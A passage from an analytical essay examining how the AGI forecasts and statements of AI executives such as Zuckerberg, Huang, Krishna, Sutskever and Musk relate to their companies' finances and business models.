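Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He joined Meta in 2013, built its research laboratory, and became the best-known sceptic of language models inside any large AI company. In a 2022 paper he proposed machines that learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. He told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He expected other methods to reach it eventually, and he dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity as nonsense. Legg, whose employer was also funded by advertising, had called AI the century's greatest risk.

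In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, announced that the company's long-term goal was to build general intelligence and share it openly. He didn't define general intelligence precisely or say when Meta expected to build it. He told The Verge that it was important to state the goal because many of the best researchers wanted to work on more ambitious problems. Few executives admit so openly that a statement about AGI is partly meant to attract recruits, though such a statement can still be sincere.

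For almost two years, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pursued AGI while its chief scientist, Yann LeCun, told audiences that the industry's main method would not achieve it. The two positions were compatible because LeCun was criticising the method rather than the goal. His scepticism also suited Meta's practice of publishing its models' weights, the numbers that allow anyone with suitable computers to run and modify the models. Publishing them looked safer if language models were nowhere near human intelligence. But his scepticism was awkward for a company trying to hire people to build better language models.

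### Superintelligence "now in sight"

JBizNews' *A Year After Its $14 Billion AI Bet* traces Meta's urgency to April 2025, when it released Llama 4, a model that disappointed many developers. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a company that labels training data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. According to Product Impact Pod's *Meta Is the Cautionary Tale About AI Every Founder Needs to Remember*, Sam Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff $100 million signing bonuses. One researcher reportedly turned down a $1.5 billion package. The $100 million figure comes from a competitor and the $1.5 billion figure from unnamed sources, but Meta was clearly paying a great deal for researchers.

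Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, on 30 July. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably, and that superintelligence was "now in sight". Later that day he told investors that it would come sooner rather than later, though probably in years rather than quarters, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025). He defined superintelligence for them as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way.

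Advisor Perspectives (2025) observed that Zuckerberg had addressed users, AI researchers and investors in turn on the same day. He told the researchers about the computing power they would have. Fortune (2025) reported that he told investors he was building an "elite, talent-dense team" and that Meta was spending so much because it had "conviction".

Meta had no successful new model, and Zuckerberg gave no evidence in the letter for his claim about self-improvement. His confidence rose after a technical setback and during a hiring campaign. That timing fits a recruiting motive better than private knowledge of a breakthrough. He may also have come to share the expectations of the people he was hiring. He said he had spent much of that quarter building the team, so he must have talked at length with researchers who thought superintelligence was close.

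Meta's business is much easier to see in how Zuckerberg wanted people to use superintelligence. He imagined a personal assistant that knows its users deeply, sees what they see through their glasses, and helps them be better friends. He expected people to spend less time in productivity software and more time creating and connecting. He wrote that others in the industry wanted to automate all valuable work and have humanity live on the proceeds. Meta sells glasses and advertising on social networks, not office software. Suleyman's vision of superintelligence at Microsoft, which included specialised medical systems, also suited his company's customers. A company's products may therefore influence what it wants advanced AI to do more than when it expects advanced AI to arrive.

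Zuckerberg was vaguer about dates in October, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, but he didn't choose between them. He argued that Meta should build computing capacity early so that it would be ready if superintelligence came soon. If it came later, he said, the computers would improve advertising and recommendations, and in the worst case Meta could stop building for a while until it needed more.

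Someone with no firm timeline could make the same argument, so it is weak evidence of Zuckerberg's own. It also understates the worst case, because AI chips lose value quickly while unused. Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025) reports that investors sent the shares plunging. The shares had jumped in July after the superintelligence letter, but Meta had also announced excellent results that day. If Zuckerberg was using superintelligence to reassure shareholders, it did not reliably work.

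### LeCun leaves and Meta closes its models

In the July letter, Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a hint that Meta might retreat from publishing its weights. In October, Zuckerberg was still telling investors that everyone benefited from Meta's open-source approach. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, its first move into proprietary foundation models according to CNBC, as quoted in Slashdot's *Will Meta's $14 Billion Bet on AI Ever Pay Off?*

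LeCun had already left Meta in November 2025, after it asked him to report to Wang, according to Product Impact Pod. He founded a company based on his own approach. Meta also cut about 600 jobs that autumn, some of them in the research lab he had built.

Money explains Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed more simply than safety does. Meta had spent over $14 billion to bring in Wang and his engineers, and an analyst quoted by CNBC wanted more proof that it could sell what they made. A company that hopes to charge for a model has little reason to give it away. Safety could also explain the decision, since nobody can recall weights once they are public, but Zuckerberg's worry had been about superintelligence, and CNBC still placed Meta far behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the market. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents* reports that three months later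 he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of hoarding information, even though he had just closed his own company's best model.

Advertising still paid for almost everything at Meta throughout this period, but the company's plan for its models changed. Zuckerberg warned about open release nine months before Meta released its first closed model. He could have been preparing the public for a commercial decision, or he could have been sincerely worried and later acted on that worry. The timing fits either explanation, and only Meta's internal discussions from mid-2025 could show which is correct.

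Zuckerberg became more specific once he had products to sell. In April 2026 he said Meta was "on track to deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people" (Meta, 2026). In July he predicted that billions of people would have a personal agent within five years, a more modest claim that is much easier to check. He also told shareholders about "entirely new enterprise opportunities" (Meta, 2026), a year after predicting that people would spend less time in productivity software. By October Meta had launched Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, and Zuckerberg was promising to make Muse, its personal agent, ten times more compute-efficient within a year and very profitable within several years, according to 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

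### Advertising no longer covers the bill

Meta took in $201 billion in 2025, but by the middle of 2026 its AI spending was using up nearly all the cash it generated. Its cash flow fell 91% in the second quarter while Zuckerberg was writing op-eds about superintelligence, according to the headline of Ortutay (2026), *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter, or 54% of revenue, up from 38% a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion, though Meta was also paying for large legal settlements. It planned to create a new class of stock to help fund its AI work. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Google had raised $20 billion of new debt, including a rare 100-year bond.

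Both companies can still operate without outside capital, but they now want it to build AI at this scale. This gives their leaders a reason to sound confident about AGI that they didn't have a few years ago. But it can't explain how Zuckerberg's confidence began, because he adopted AGI as a goal in January 2024, and Meta still had free cash flow of $10.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, just after his superintelligence letter.

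These dates are a problem for Belsunces Gonçalves, who attributes the hype about AGI to the logic of venture capital, because neither Google nor Meta relied on venture capital when Hassabis and Zuckerberg made their boldest statements. In November 2025 the hosts of TBPN, a technology talk show, sorted chief executives by how strongly they believed in AGI and how much their companies needed it. According to TBPN Digest's *Breaking down the AI leadership landscape* (2025), they counted Google's Sundar Pichai as a firm believer and thought Zuckerberg was becoming one, but judged that both companies could survive without AGI. These are only the hosts' impressions, and the digest also lists Pichai among the believers most vulnerable if AGI fails to arrive. Still, if financial need produces belief in AGI, it is hard to explain why executives whose companies don't need AGI would believe in it.

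### What else could explain the difference

The founders' prior conviction explains DeepMind's public position on AGI better than any commercial motive does. They set out to build AGI when the idea was unfashionable, and they kept that aim through a sale and a change of leadership. Prior conviction explains much less at Meta, where Zuckerberg spent 20 years building social networks before he announced that AGI was a goal. The best-supported explanation for his position is the need to recruit, because he gave that reason himself.

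Falling behind may have had the same effect on both companies. Meta's leader began to talk about superintelligence after Llama 4 disappointed people, and Hassabis shortened his forecast as Gemini slipped down the rankings. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the whole field was advancing in 2026, which is reason enough for Hassabis to change his forecast. But a laboratory that is behind has to persuade researchers to stay or join, and they are more likely to if they think the most important work is still to come. Persuading customers matters less in this case. Micah Hill-Smith, whose firm compiles the index that Nolan cites, thinks having the best model is close to a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well without it because it also owns the chips, the cloud and the applications.

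Research culture mattered too, but at Meta it was easy to replace. LeCun had built a laboratory where a leading scientist could publicly doubt the method most of the industry favoured. Zuckerberg then put a start-up founder in charge instead of a veteran researcher. Murphy, who covered the appointment for the *Financial Times*, saw it as a bet that an outsider would bring urgency. LeCun said much the same about language models before and after Meta changed direction, so there is no sign that his employer's interests influenced his views. Meta's public position changed because Zuckerberg changed his own and chose different people to run the research.

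## Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Mistral: selling chips and business software

Nvidia, IBM, Cohere and Mistral can all prosper without being first to AGI. Nvidia designs the chips that most AI companies use to train and run their models. IBM sells software and consulting to large organisations. Cohere, a Canadian start-up, and Mistral, a French one, sell models that businesses and governments can adapt and run on their own computers. If companies' beliefs about AGI follow their business models, the leaders of all four should show little interest in talk of AGI. Those of IBM, Cohere and Mistral do show little interest, but Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and chief executive, has said more than once in 2026 that AGI is already here.

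### From "within five years" to "now"

| When Huang spoke | What he said | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Within five years | A computer that does about as well as people on tests |
| March 2024 | Within five years | Very good results on a specified set of human tests |
| March 2026 | Already achieved | An AI that can start and run a technology company worth over $1 billion |
| 26 August 2026 | Already achieved "for many tasks" | None |
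| 6 September 2026 | Arrived, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | None |

In 2024 Huang added that AGI might be much further off under other definitions, because scientists don't agree on how to describe the human mind. His forecast was careful, and it was a good one by the definition he used.

The March 2026 claim was looser. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Fridman, the host, proposed the definition. He asked how long it would be before an AI could essentially do Huang's job, and suggested five to 20 years. Huang answered, "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had specified a billion dollars but hadn't said the business must last. An AI agent, he said, might write a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business could fold soon afterwards. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

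So Huang thought an AI might succeed once by luck but did not think it could do his job, a qualification the headlines left out. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, compared Huang's claim with recent research papers that found AGI had not been achieved and proposed new ways to measure it.

In August an analyst asked Huang how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for chips. He replied that demand would "inflect further" and that milestones like AGI were "kind of senseless at this point", according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Eleven days later he declared on X that AGI had arrived. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that this time he didn't mention the billion-dollar company. Huang said OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, after deleting a post that put the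 number at 300,000. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that 400,000 more were coming. The post is poor evidence about AI because it doesn't define AGI, but it works well as advertising for Nvidia's chips.

### What a chip seller needs people to believe

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. He does, but Nvidia didn't need his post on X to find buyers this year, because it already had more orders than it could fill. In August, Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier. Huang told analysts that he had enough supply to grow about 70% the following year and that demand was much higher than that.

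Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after the post, and had also fallen 0.3% after the March podcast. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15%. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, thought investors were rewarding the companies most exposed to OpenAI.

Nvidia is most exposed to people's expectations for the next few years. Huang said that customers often have to secure land and power two or three years ahead, so what they build in 2029 depends on what they believe today. Nvidia has also made long-term commitments. An analyst on the August call put its supply orders, guarantees and investments at about $500 billion over several years. If customers lost faith in AI's progress, Nvidia would still owe much of that money.

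Nvidia also needs many buyers. About half of its business comes from outside the largest cloud companies, and Huang said this part of the business was doubling every year. Some of its biggest customers, including OpenAI, are designing their own chips. If most people came to believe that one laboratory would reach AGI first and leave everyone else behind, investors might stop funding the others, and Nvidia would then depend on a customer with both the money and the motive to replace it. Huang is better off if every company and government has to buy AI. He told the analysts, "So long as models succeed, I'm very happy."

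This helps explain how he could call AGI milestones senseless in August and announce one in September. Both remarks suggest that AI has no end point ahead and will keep needing more computing. He said an AI agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person using the same model, and that Nvidia's 40,000 or so employees might one day have 4 million agents running around the clock. AGI that has already arrived and left everyone busier is about the best version of AGI for a chip company's business.

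A chip seller also does better with few restrictions, and this brings Huang into conflict with people who think AI might be catastrophic.

### Huang against the pessimists

In June 2025 Huang told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Dario Amodei says. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. In January 2026 Huang complained on the podcast *No Priors* that constant talk of doom was scaring people away from investing in AI, including in work that would make it safer. He also suggested that chief executives who ask governments for more regulation have conflicts of interest.

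That last point is fair, and it applies to Huang too. Nvidia wants to sell advanced chips to China, and Anthropic has supported limits on those sales. Each company's view of AI's dangers fits its position on chip sales. But we can't judge whether Huang is wrong from Nvidia's business interest, and he has a real argument.

His favourite example, which he gave Fridman, is radiology. AI researchers predicted that computers would read scans better than people and that radiologists would disappear. Huang thinks the first prediction came true around 2020. The number of radiologists grew anyway, because faster scanning let hospitals treat more patients. He distinguishes a job's tasks, such as reading scans, from its purpose, which in radiology is to diagnose disease. Automating the task made diagnosis easier. He also says the warnings did harm by putting people off a profession that is now short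 of staff.

The radiology example is a good argument against predicting job losses from a single impressive test result, but it is much weaker evidence about AGI. Radiologists kept their jobs because computers couldn't do all of the work, whereas an AI that could start and run a company would be fulfilling the purpose of a job as well as doing its tasks. Huang can't easily reassure workers with radiology while also saying that AI does a chief executive's job. Satya Nadella's argument that people will always move on to new cognitive work also fails to account for an AI that could do the new work. The example has little bearing on whether AI could help someone attack a power grid. Huang also offered no evidence that warnings caused the shortage of radiologists, rather than training costs or an ageing population.

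### Krishna's one per cent

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, has the opposite view of AGI. In December 2025 he said on a podcast by The Verge that today's technologies had a 0% to 1% chance of reaching it. He also made an argument about money alongside this estimate, and people often conflate the two.

The money argument starts with a data centre that draws one gigawatt of power. Morgan (2025), in *IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, gives the steps:

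1. Building one and filling it with chips costs about $80 billion.
2. Companies chasing AGI have plans for around 100 gigawatts, or $8 trillion.
3. They would need about $800 billion a year in profit "just to pay for the interest".
4. The equipment lasts five years, and then they have to buy it again.

Krishna concluded that there was no way to earn a return on this spending. Fortune (2025) reports that he attributed it partly to the race to reach AGI first.

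Morgan thought $80 billion a gigawatt was a bit high and had heard $50 billion. Huang, who has no reason to exaggerate what his customers must pay, said $60 billion in August 2026, of which $40 billion could go to Nvidia. Krishna's interest figure also assumes a rate of 10%, which is steep for companies as rich as Google. With Huang's price and a 5% rate, the interest on 100 gigawatts falls to $300 billion a year. But Krishna's $800 billion left out the replacements in his fourth step. Replacing only Nvidia's share every five years would add $800 billion a year. The total would then be $1.1 trillion a year, which is more than Krishna's figure even with his weakest assumptions replaced.

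Krishna's figures show that the industry needs enormous revenue, but not whether it will get it. In June 2026 he updated them to 125 gigawatts and $8–12 trillion. In Masters of Scale's *IBM’s $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he said this would require $4 trillion of extra revenue in the best case, and asked where it would come from. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, about a sixtieth of that. Two more years of its recent tenfold growth would take it past $4 trillion, though hardly any company that large has grown so fast.

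Some of Krishna's evidence also points the other way. He told the same audience that the hourly price of renting AI chips had doubled in six months, which suggests a shortage. He also said everybody in tech was losing money on AI, but Nvidia wasn't, and Anthropic made an operating profit that quarter.

Whether AGI is possible is a separate question. AI companies could build it and still lose money if competition forced them to sell it cheaply. Basil Halperin, an economist Roytburg interviewed, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic could end up like Uber and Lyft, which earn money but much less than Google or Apple.

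Krishna gave those odds because he thought AGI "will require more technologies than the current LLM path". (An LLM is a large language model.) He said only that combining language models with firm, structured knowledge might be one route. This was a respectable position. Yann LeCun holds a similar one, and most researchers in the March 2025 survey doubted that scaling would be enough. But someone with those doubts might still allow a 20% chance, and Krishna allowed 1% at most. To be that sure, he would need to know of an obstacle that language models can't get past, and he didn't name one.

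An estimate that low has become harder to defend in the year since. OpenAI's agents now carry out research tasks that would take a skilled person days, and Anthropic expects AI to double the pace of its own progress. Someone who thought such advances nearly impossible with this approach ought to have raised his estimate. Krishna could answer that nobody has reached AGI by a strict standard. Halperin agrees, and says GPT-5.6 needed three hours of supervision to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. Krishna could also say that training models by trial and error and giving them tools counts as the extra technology he had in mind. But companies were already doing both when he spoke, and if every improvement counts as a new technology, no result could prove him wrong.

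In the June interview he gave no odds for AGI at all. He talked about costs.

### What IBM would like its customers to conclude

Krishna says IBM is "not a foundation model provider", meaning it doesn't compete to build the large general models that others adapt. Caixin's *【商圈】放弃大模型 克里希纳能否带领IBM完成大象转身？* (2026) reports that IBM has given up on large models and is betting on specialised ones and software subscriptions, while AI takes work from its consulting business. IBM makes money by helping clients choose among models and run them safely, often on their own machines.

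Krishna's forecasts suit that business closely, because each change he predicts would bring IBM customers. He expects foundation models to become commodities within about three years, so that customers can switch between them at little cost, and he expects the price of using the big ones to rise. He compares the big models to an 18-wheel lorry that people are using for the school run, and says smaller models cost a hundredth as much to operate. By November he was predicting that within three to five years open-weight models, which anyone can download, would handle 80% of the text that AI processes, according to EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026).

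In June he admitted that there was "very little demand" for smaller models or for running them on a company's own premises, but he predicted that this would change within 24 months. His view of where AI is going therefore amounts to a forecast that buyers will soon want what IBM sells.

Morgan reads Krishna's views in two ways. They may be sour grapes, because Nvidia rather than IBM supplies the AI boom, or the caution of an adult who knows what large companies need. IBM's history gives some support to both readings. Its Watson system won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and Krishna concedes that IBM then rushed it into health care, an industry it knew nothing about. Having watched his own company oversell AI, he may have learned to distrust the next promise. But he also said that IBM didn't miss technologies such as public cloud computing "for lack of knowledge". He explained, "You miss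 them because the business model doesn't align."

That is an insider's description of motivated belief, or something close to it. If IBM's people could understand cloud computing and still not act on it because it didn't fit the business, they could do the same with AGI.

Krishna had dismissed people who extrapolate from rapid progress in language models, but he did the same with quantum computing, a field where IBM hopes to lead and is investing $10 billion. He told the June audience that quantum computers had simulated a molecule of five atoms in the summer of 2025, one of 300 that winter and one of 12,000 in April, and that he expected to double that in a month or two. He predicted that this would lead to a new way of finding drugs, and he may well be right.

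There are limits to how far self-interest explains him. In December he called current AI "incredibly useful" for business, and Williams, in *IBM’s Krishna*, reports that he denied it was a bubble. That could just be a salesman's caution, since IBM's own AI business had passed $4 billion in annual recurring revenue by early 2026, according to Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*. His response to Anthropic's Mythos is better evidence of an open mind. He said it had found no flaws that IBM's experts couldn't find with other models, but that it let people with average skills do the same, which worried him. IBM then put $5 billion into a project to repair open-source software. (It will charge for the repairs.)

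### "Creating God"

Cohere's leaders know the technology at least as well as anyone at OpenAI. Aidan Gomez, its chief executive, and seven others wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Nick Frosst, another co-founder, worked at Google with Geoffrey Hinton. If expertise led people to expect AGI soon, Gomez and Frosst should expect it.

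Frosst told the *New York Times* in May 2025 that the technology people were building was not sufficient to reach AGI, because language models take in words and predict the next most likely word, which is very different from what people do. The concern has some basis, since a system that learns from text may pick up what people usually write and miss what is true, or fail when a situation resembles nothing in its training. But we can't tell what a system can do just from how it learns. Predicting the next line of a proof can require following the proof, and OpenAI's research agents still work by predicting words. By 2025, developers were also training models on whether they got the right answer.

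Gomez has mostly objected to how talk of AGI affects policy. He told the *Guardian* in 2023 that existential risk deserved study, but that dwelling on it could distract politicians from nearer problems, such as the spread of misinformation. That is a claim about how politicians should use their time, so someone who expected AGI in ten years could accept it.

Arthur Mensch, who left Google DeepMind to co-found Mistral in 2023, was blunter. He told the *New York Times* in April 2024 that "the whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God", and that as a strong atheist he didn't believe in it. His remark fairly describes how some people in the industry talk, but it fails as an argument against AGI, because OpenAI defines AGI by paid work, and imagining a machine that does such work well doesn't require religious faith. Mensch was more worried that American AI companies would shape how the rest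 of the world thinks. European governments that share this worry have a reason to buy from Mistral.

Neither Cohere nor Mistral had the money to match the frontier laboratories. Cohere raised $500 million in the summer of 2025 and Mistral raised €1.7 billion that September, compared with OpenAI's $40 billion round that spring. Cohere advertised that its main model that year could run on two chips, which suits a bank that wants to keep its data on its own premises. Companies like these gain a great deal if buyers decide they don't need the most capable model, much as Anthropic gains if buyers decide they do. If Amodei's forecasts should be discounted because he sells frontier models, Frosst's should be discounted by about as much.

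Selection explains this pattern at least as well as strategy does. In 2019 and in 2023, researchers with the records of Gomez, Frosst and Mensch could have joined laboratories that were trying to build AGI. Those who thought AGI was close had good reason to join, while those who thought it was a fantasy were more likely to start a business selling software. Their scepticism could therefore be sincere and still suit their products. The statements date from 2023 to 2025, before the strongest evidence of what such models can do, so they are a better guide to what the three men thought while building their companies than to who was right.

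### Sellers who say it has already happened

Huang is the clearest exception to the idea that only companies racing for AGI talk it up. Nvidia doesn't need outside capital and isn't trying to build AGI first. Another exception is Ali Ghodsi, the chief executive of Databricks, which sells data software to businesses. He said in September 2025 that AGI was already here and that the pursuit of superintelligence was misguided.

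Neither man fits a simple rule that specialised vendors play down AGI, but what they say is still convenient. Customers may put off buying if they expect a far better machine in two years, and may want the government to step in if they fear it. Telling them that AGI has arrived and turned out to be a useful tool removes both worries. So does telling them, as Krishna and Mensch do, that it isn't coming. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Mistral, so it stands to make money whichever of them the customer believes.

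## Start-ups that raised money on a belief about AGI

Nvidia has also invested in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a start-up that had no product or revenue. OpenAI can show investors its users and Anthropic can show its sales, but founders with nothing to sell can offer only themselves and their beliefs. If the need for capital produces short timelines, these founders should give the industry's earliest dates for AGI. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, does so, but Ilya Sutskever, who runs SSI, said it could take up to 20 years, and Yann LeCun's company AMI Labs raised a billion dollars on the claim that language models are a dead end.

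### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and took part in the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023. He left in May 2024 and co-founded SSI a month later to build superintelligence with no products along the way. IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026) reports that SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of about $5 billion, when it had ten employees. In April 2025, still without a product, it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion.

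In a November 2025 interview (*Ilya Sutskever*), Patel asked Sutskever when a system would be able to learn as well as a person. Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or between 2030 and 2045. At the time, Demis Hassabis was forecasting AGI in five to ten years.

Sutskever thinks today's models generalise far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well will probably have the better career. Companies train the models on every competition problem they can find, yet the models still bring back one bug while fixing another. He doubted that a hundred times more scale would transform everything, and he expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". Three days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements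 but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

This is a cautious forecast, but it suited SSI. Patel pointed out that by public estimates OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. If scale decides which company succeeds, SSI has already lost. Sutskever replied that his rivals spread their computing over many projects, and that great ideas have needed little computing. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped create, used two chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. But Patel noted that researchers adopted the transformer because it kept working at larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. A small laboratory could therefore have the right idea but lack the computing to confirm it.

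He would not say what his own idea was, because "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely". Outsiders therefore can't judge it.

In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment that would let SSI increase its computing power about tenfold. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) quotes SSI's post that day: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Eight months earlier, Sutskever had told Patel that SSI had enough computing power to prove its ideas but would need more to build the best possible system. SSI had previously played down scale, so the timing of its post looks opportunistic, but the post fits the order of events Sutskever had described.

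Nvidia invested after getting "rare access" to the research, according to the announcement reprinted in StorageNewsletter's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence and Nvidia Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership*. Its willingness to pay is some evidence that there was something to see. It would be better evidence if Nvidia didn't sell chips. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the stake at $5 billion, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) expects much of that to come back as purchases of Nvidia's processors. SSI had mainly used Google's chips until then, so Nvidia was also taking a customer from a rival. (Globes puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion including Nvidia's money, while 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026) cites PitchBook for $7 billion before it.)

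SSI's plan to sell nothing before superintelligence has weakened. When Patel asked whether it still stood, Sutskever said "Maybe". He gave two reasons he might change it: timelines could turn out to be long, and people may need to see powerful AI to understand it. The usual suspicion is that a company's business shapes its beliefs about AGI, but the first reason works the other way, because a company that expects to wait 15 years needs something to sell in the meantime. By August, Globes was reporting that investors were thought to be pressing for a product, and one of them, Gavin Baker, said SSI's first language model was only days away. Investors may have pushed Sutskever towards a product, but he had given his own reasons for changing the plan long before.

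He also turned down an offer from Meta to buy SSI in 2025. His co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta and, as Sutskever put it, enjoyed "a lot of near-term liquidity". Turning down guaranteed money is stronger evidence of Sutskever's conviction than any forecast, although he may also have expected to make more later, since SSI's value had just grown sixfold.

### Musk's dates

Musk makes forecasts much more often than Sutskever, and some of the dates he predicted have passed. xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024, another $6 billion that December and $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion and sold shares to the public in June.

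| When Musk spoke | What he expected | Due | Result | His AI business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people in under five years | Mid-2025 | Missed | No AI laboratory |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | xAI weeks from closing a $6 billion round |
| April 2024 | AI exceeds all people combined | 2029 | Not yet due | As above |
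| Before June 2026 | xAI may come close to AGI | End of 2026 | Too vague to score | xAI raising money, then part of SpaceX |
| July 2026 | AI exceeds all people combined | About 2031 | Not yet due | SpaceX newly listed |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Not yet due | As above |

Musk made the 2020 forecast to the *New York Times*. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) compares the April 2024 forecast with the one from August 2026 and concludes that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a little unfair, because the forecasts differ. The later one leaves out physical work, but being superhuman at everything digital is a higher standard than being smarter than any one person.

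Musk's forecasts of when AI will exceed humanity's combined intelligence are easier to compare. In April 2024 he expected it to take five years. In July 2026 he told *The Economist* that it would take roughly five years from then, according to *Elon Musk on AI*, a forum summary by SmokingJoe (2026). His predicted date had moved back by about 27 months, the time between the two forecasts, so nothing that happened in between had changed his estimate of how long it would take.

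News reports make Musk's forecasts look more erratic than they are. The headline of Ingham (2026), *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, omits that he meant combined human intelligence. Two months later Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, reported that Musk expected AI to surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest. These are two different milestones, but someone who read only the headlines would think he had brought his date forward by about three years over the summer.

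In 2024, Elon Musk based his AGI forecast on the growth in computing power devoted to AI. He thought it was increasing tenfold at least every nine months, which would mean about 200-fold growth by the end of 2025. But that growth rate can't be used to date AGI without an estimate of how much computing power AGI needs, and he gave none. The argument also suited xAI, which relies on building very large computing clusters, as the Ukrainian site InternetUA notes.

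The timing fits the fundraising explanation only in part. Musk made his April 2024 forecast weeks before a large round closed, but xAI, like OpenAI, raised money so often that this means little. He had also given a short date in 2020, when he had no AI laboratory to fund. He made his boldest forecast of 2026 two months after SpaceX had collected its investors' money, though he still had a reason to excite shareholders because SpaceX's share price fell sharply after the listing. His predicted wait for AGI shrank from five years in 2020 to less than two in 2024, but between those dates OpenAI released GPT-4 and Musk founded xAI, and either could explain the change.

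Marcus offered Musk a million-dollar bet on each of the two forecasts and got no reply. Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because a million dollars is a trivial sum to him and losing to a critic would be embarrassing.

Musk has missed twice, so his endorsement of 2027 should hardly change anyone's estimate of that date. The date could still be right. AI has advanced a great deal since April 2024, and anyone who keeps giving short dates will eventually be right if AGI arrives.

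### Asking for a pause while starting a laboratory

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter appeared on 22 March, 13 days after he incorporated xAI in Nevada. He didn't announce the company until July.

Commercial interest is the obvious explanation for Musk's support for a pause, and it may be the right one. A pause would not have slowed xAI, which had no model in training, and it would have held OpenAI back while Musk hired. But many people with no company to protect signed the same letter, and Musk had helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because he feared what Google might build. In 2024, when xAI did have models, he supported SB 1047, a California safety bill that would have applied to the company.

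He has continued to warn about AI alongside his forecasts. In the *Economist* interview he doubted that people would still be in control in ten years, and compared the coming gap between AI and humans to that between humans and chimpanzees. He had earlier put the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%. He proposed that rival laboratories review one another's frontier models for a week or two before release, a delay that would do little harm to any one company because it would apply to all of them. In September he supported Dario Amodei's call for the industry to slow down, but in August he had been explaining why his company needed to build powerful AI before others did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, could make no sense of his reason.

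Musk's warnings and forecasts are consistent if he thinks AI is unstoppable, as he told *The Economist*. With that belief, he can also justify building it, which he would presumably like to do anyway.

### A billion dollars against language models

After leaving Meta, LeCun started AMI Labs to build "world models", systems that learn how the physical world works, as he had proposed in 2022. His JEPA design predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and ignores details that nobody could foresee. If someone pushes a glass off a table, the system should predict that the glass will fall and probably break, but not where each shard will land.

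Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts AMI's funding at $1.03 billion. It also reports that late-May papers from researchers around LeCun supported the theory behind JEPA but found that current JEPA models were still brittle. So investors had funded an approach that did not yet work reliably.

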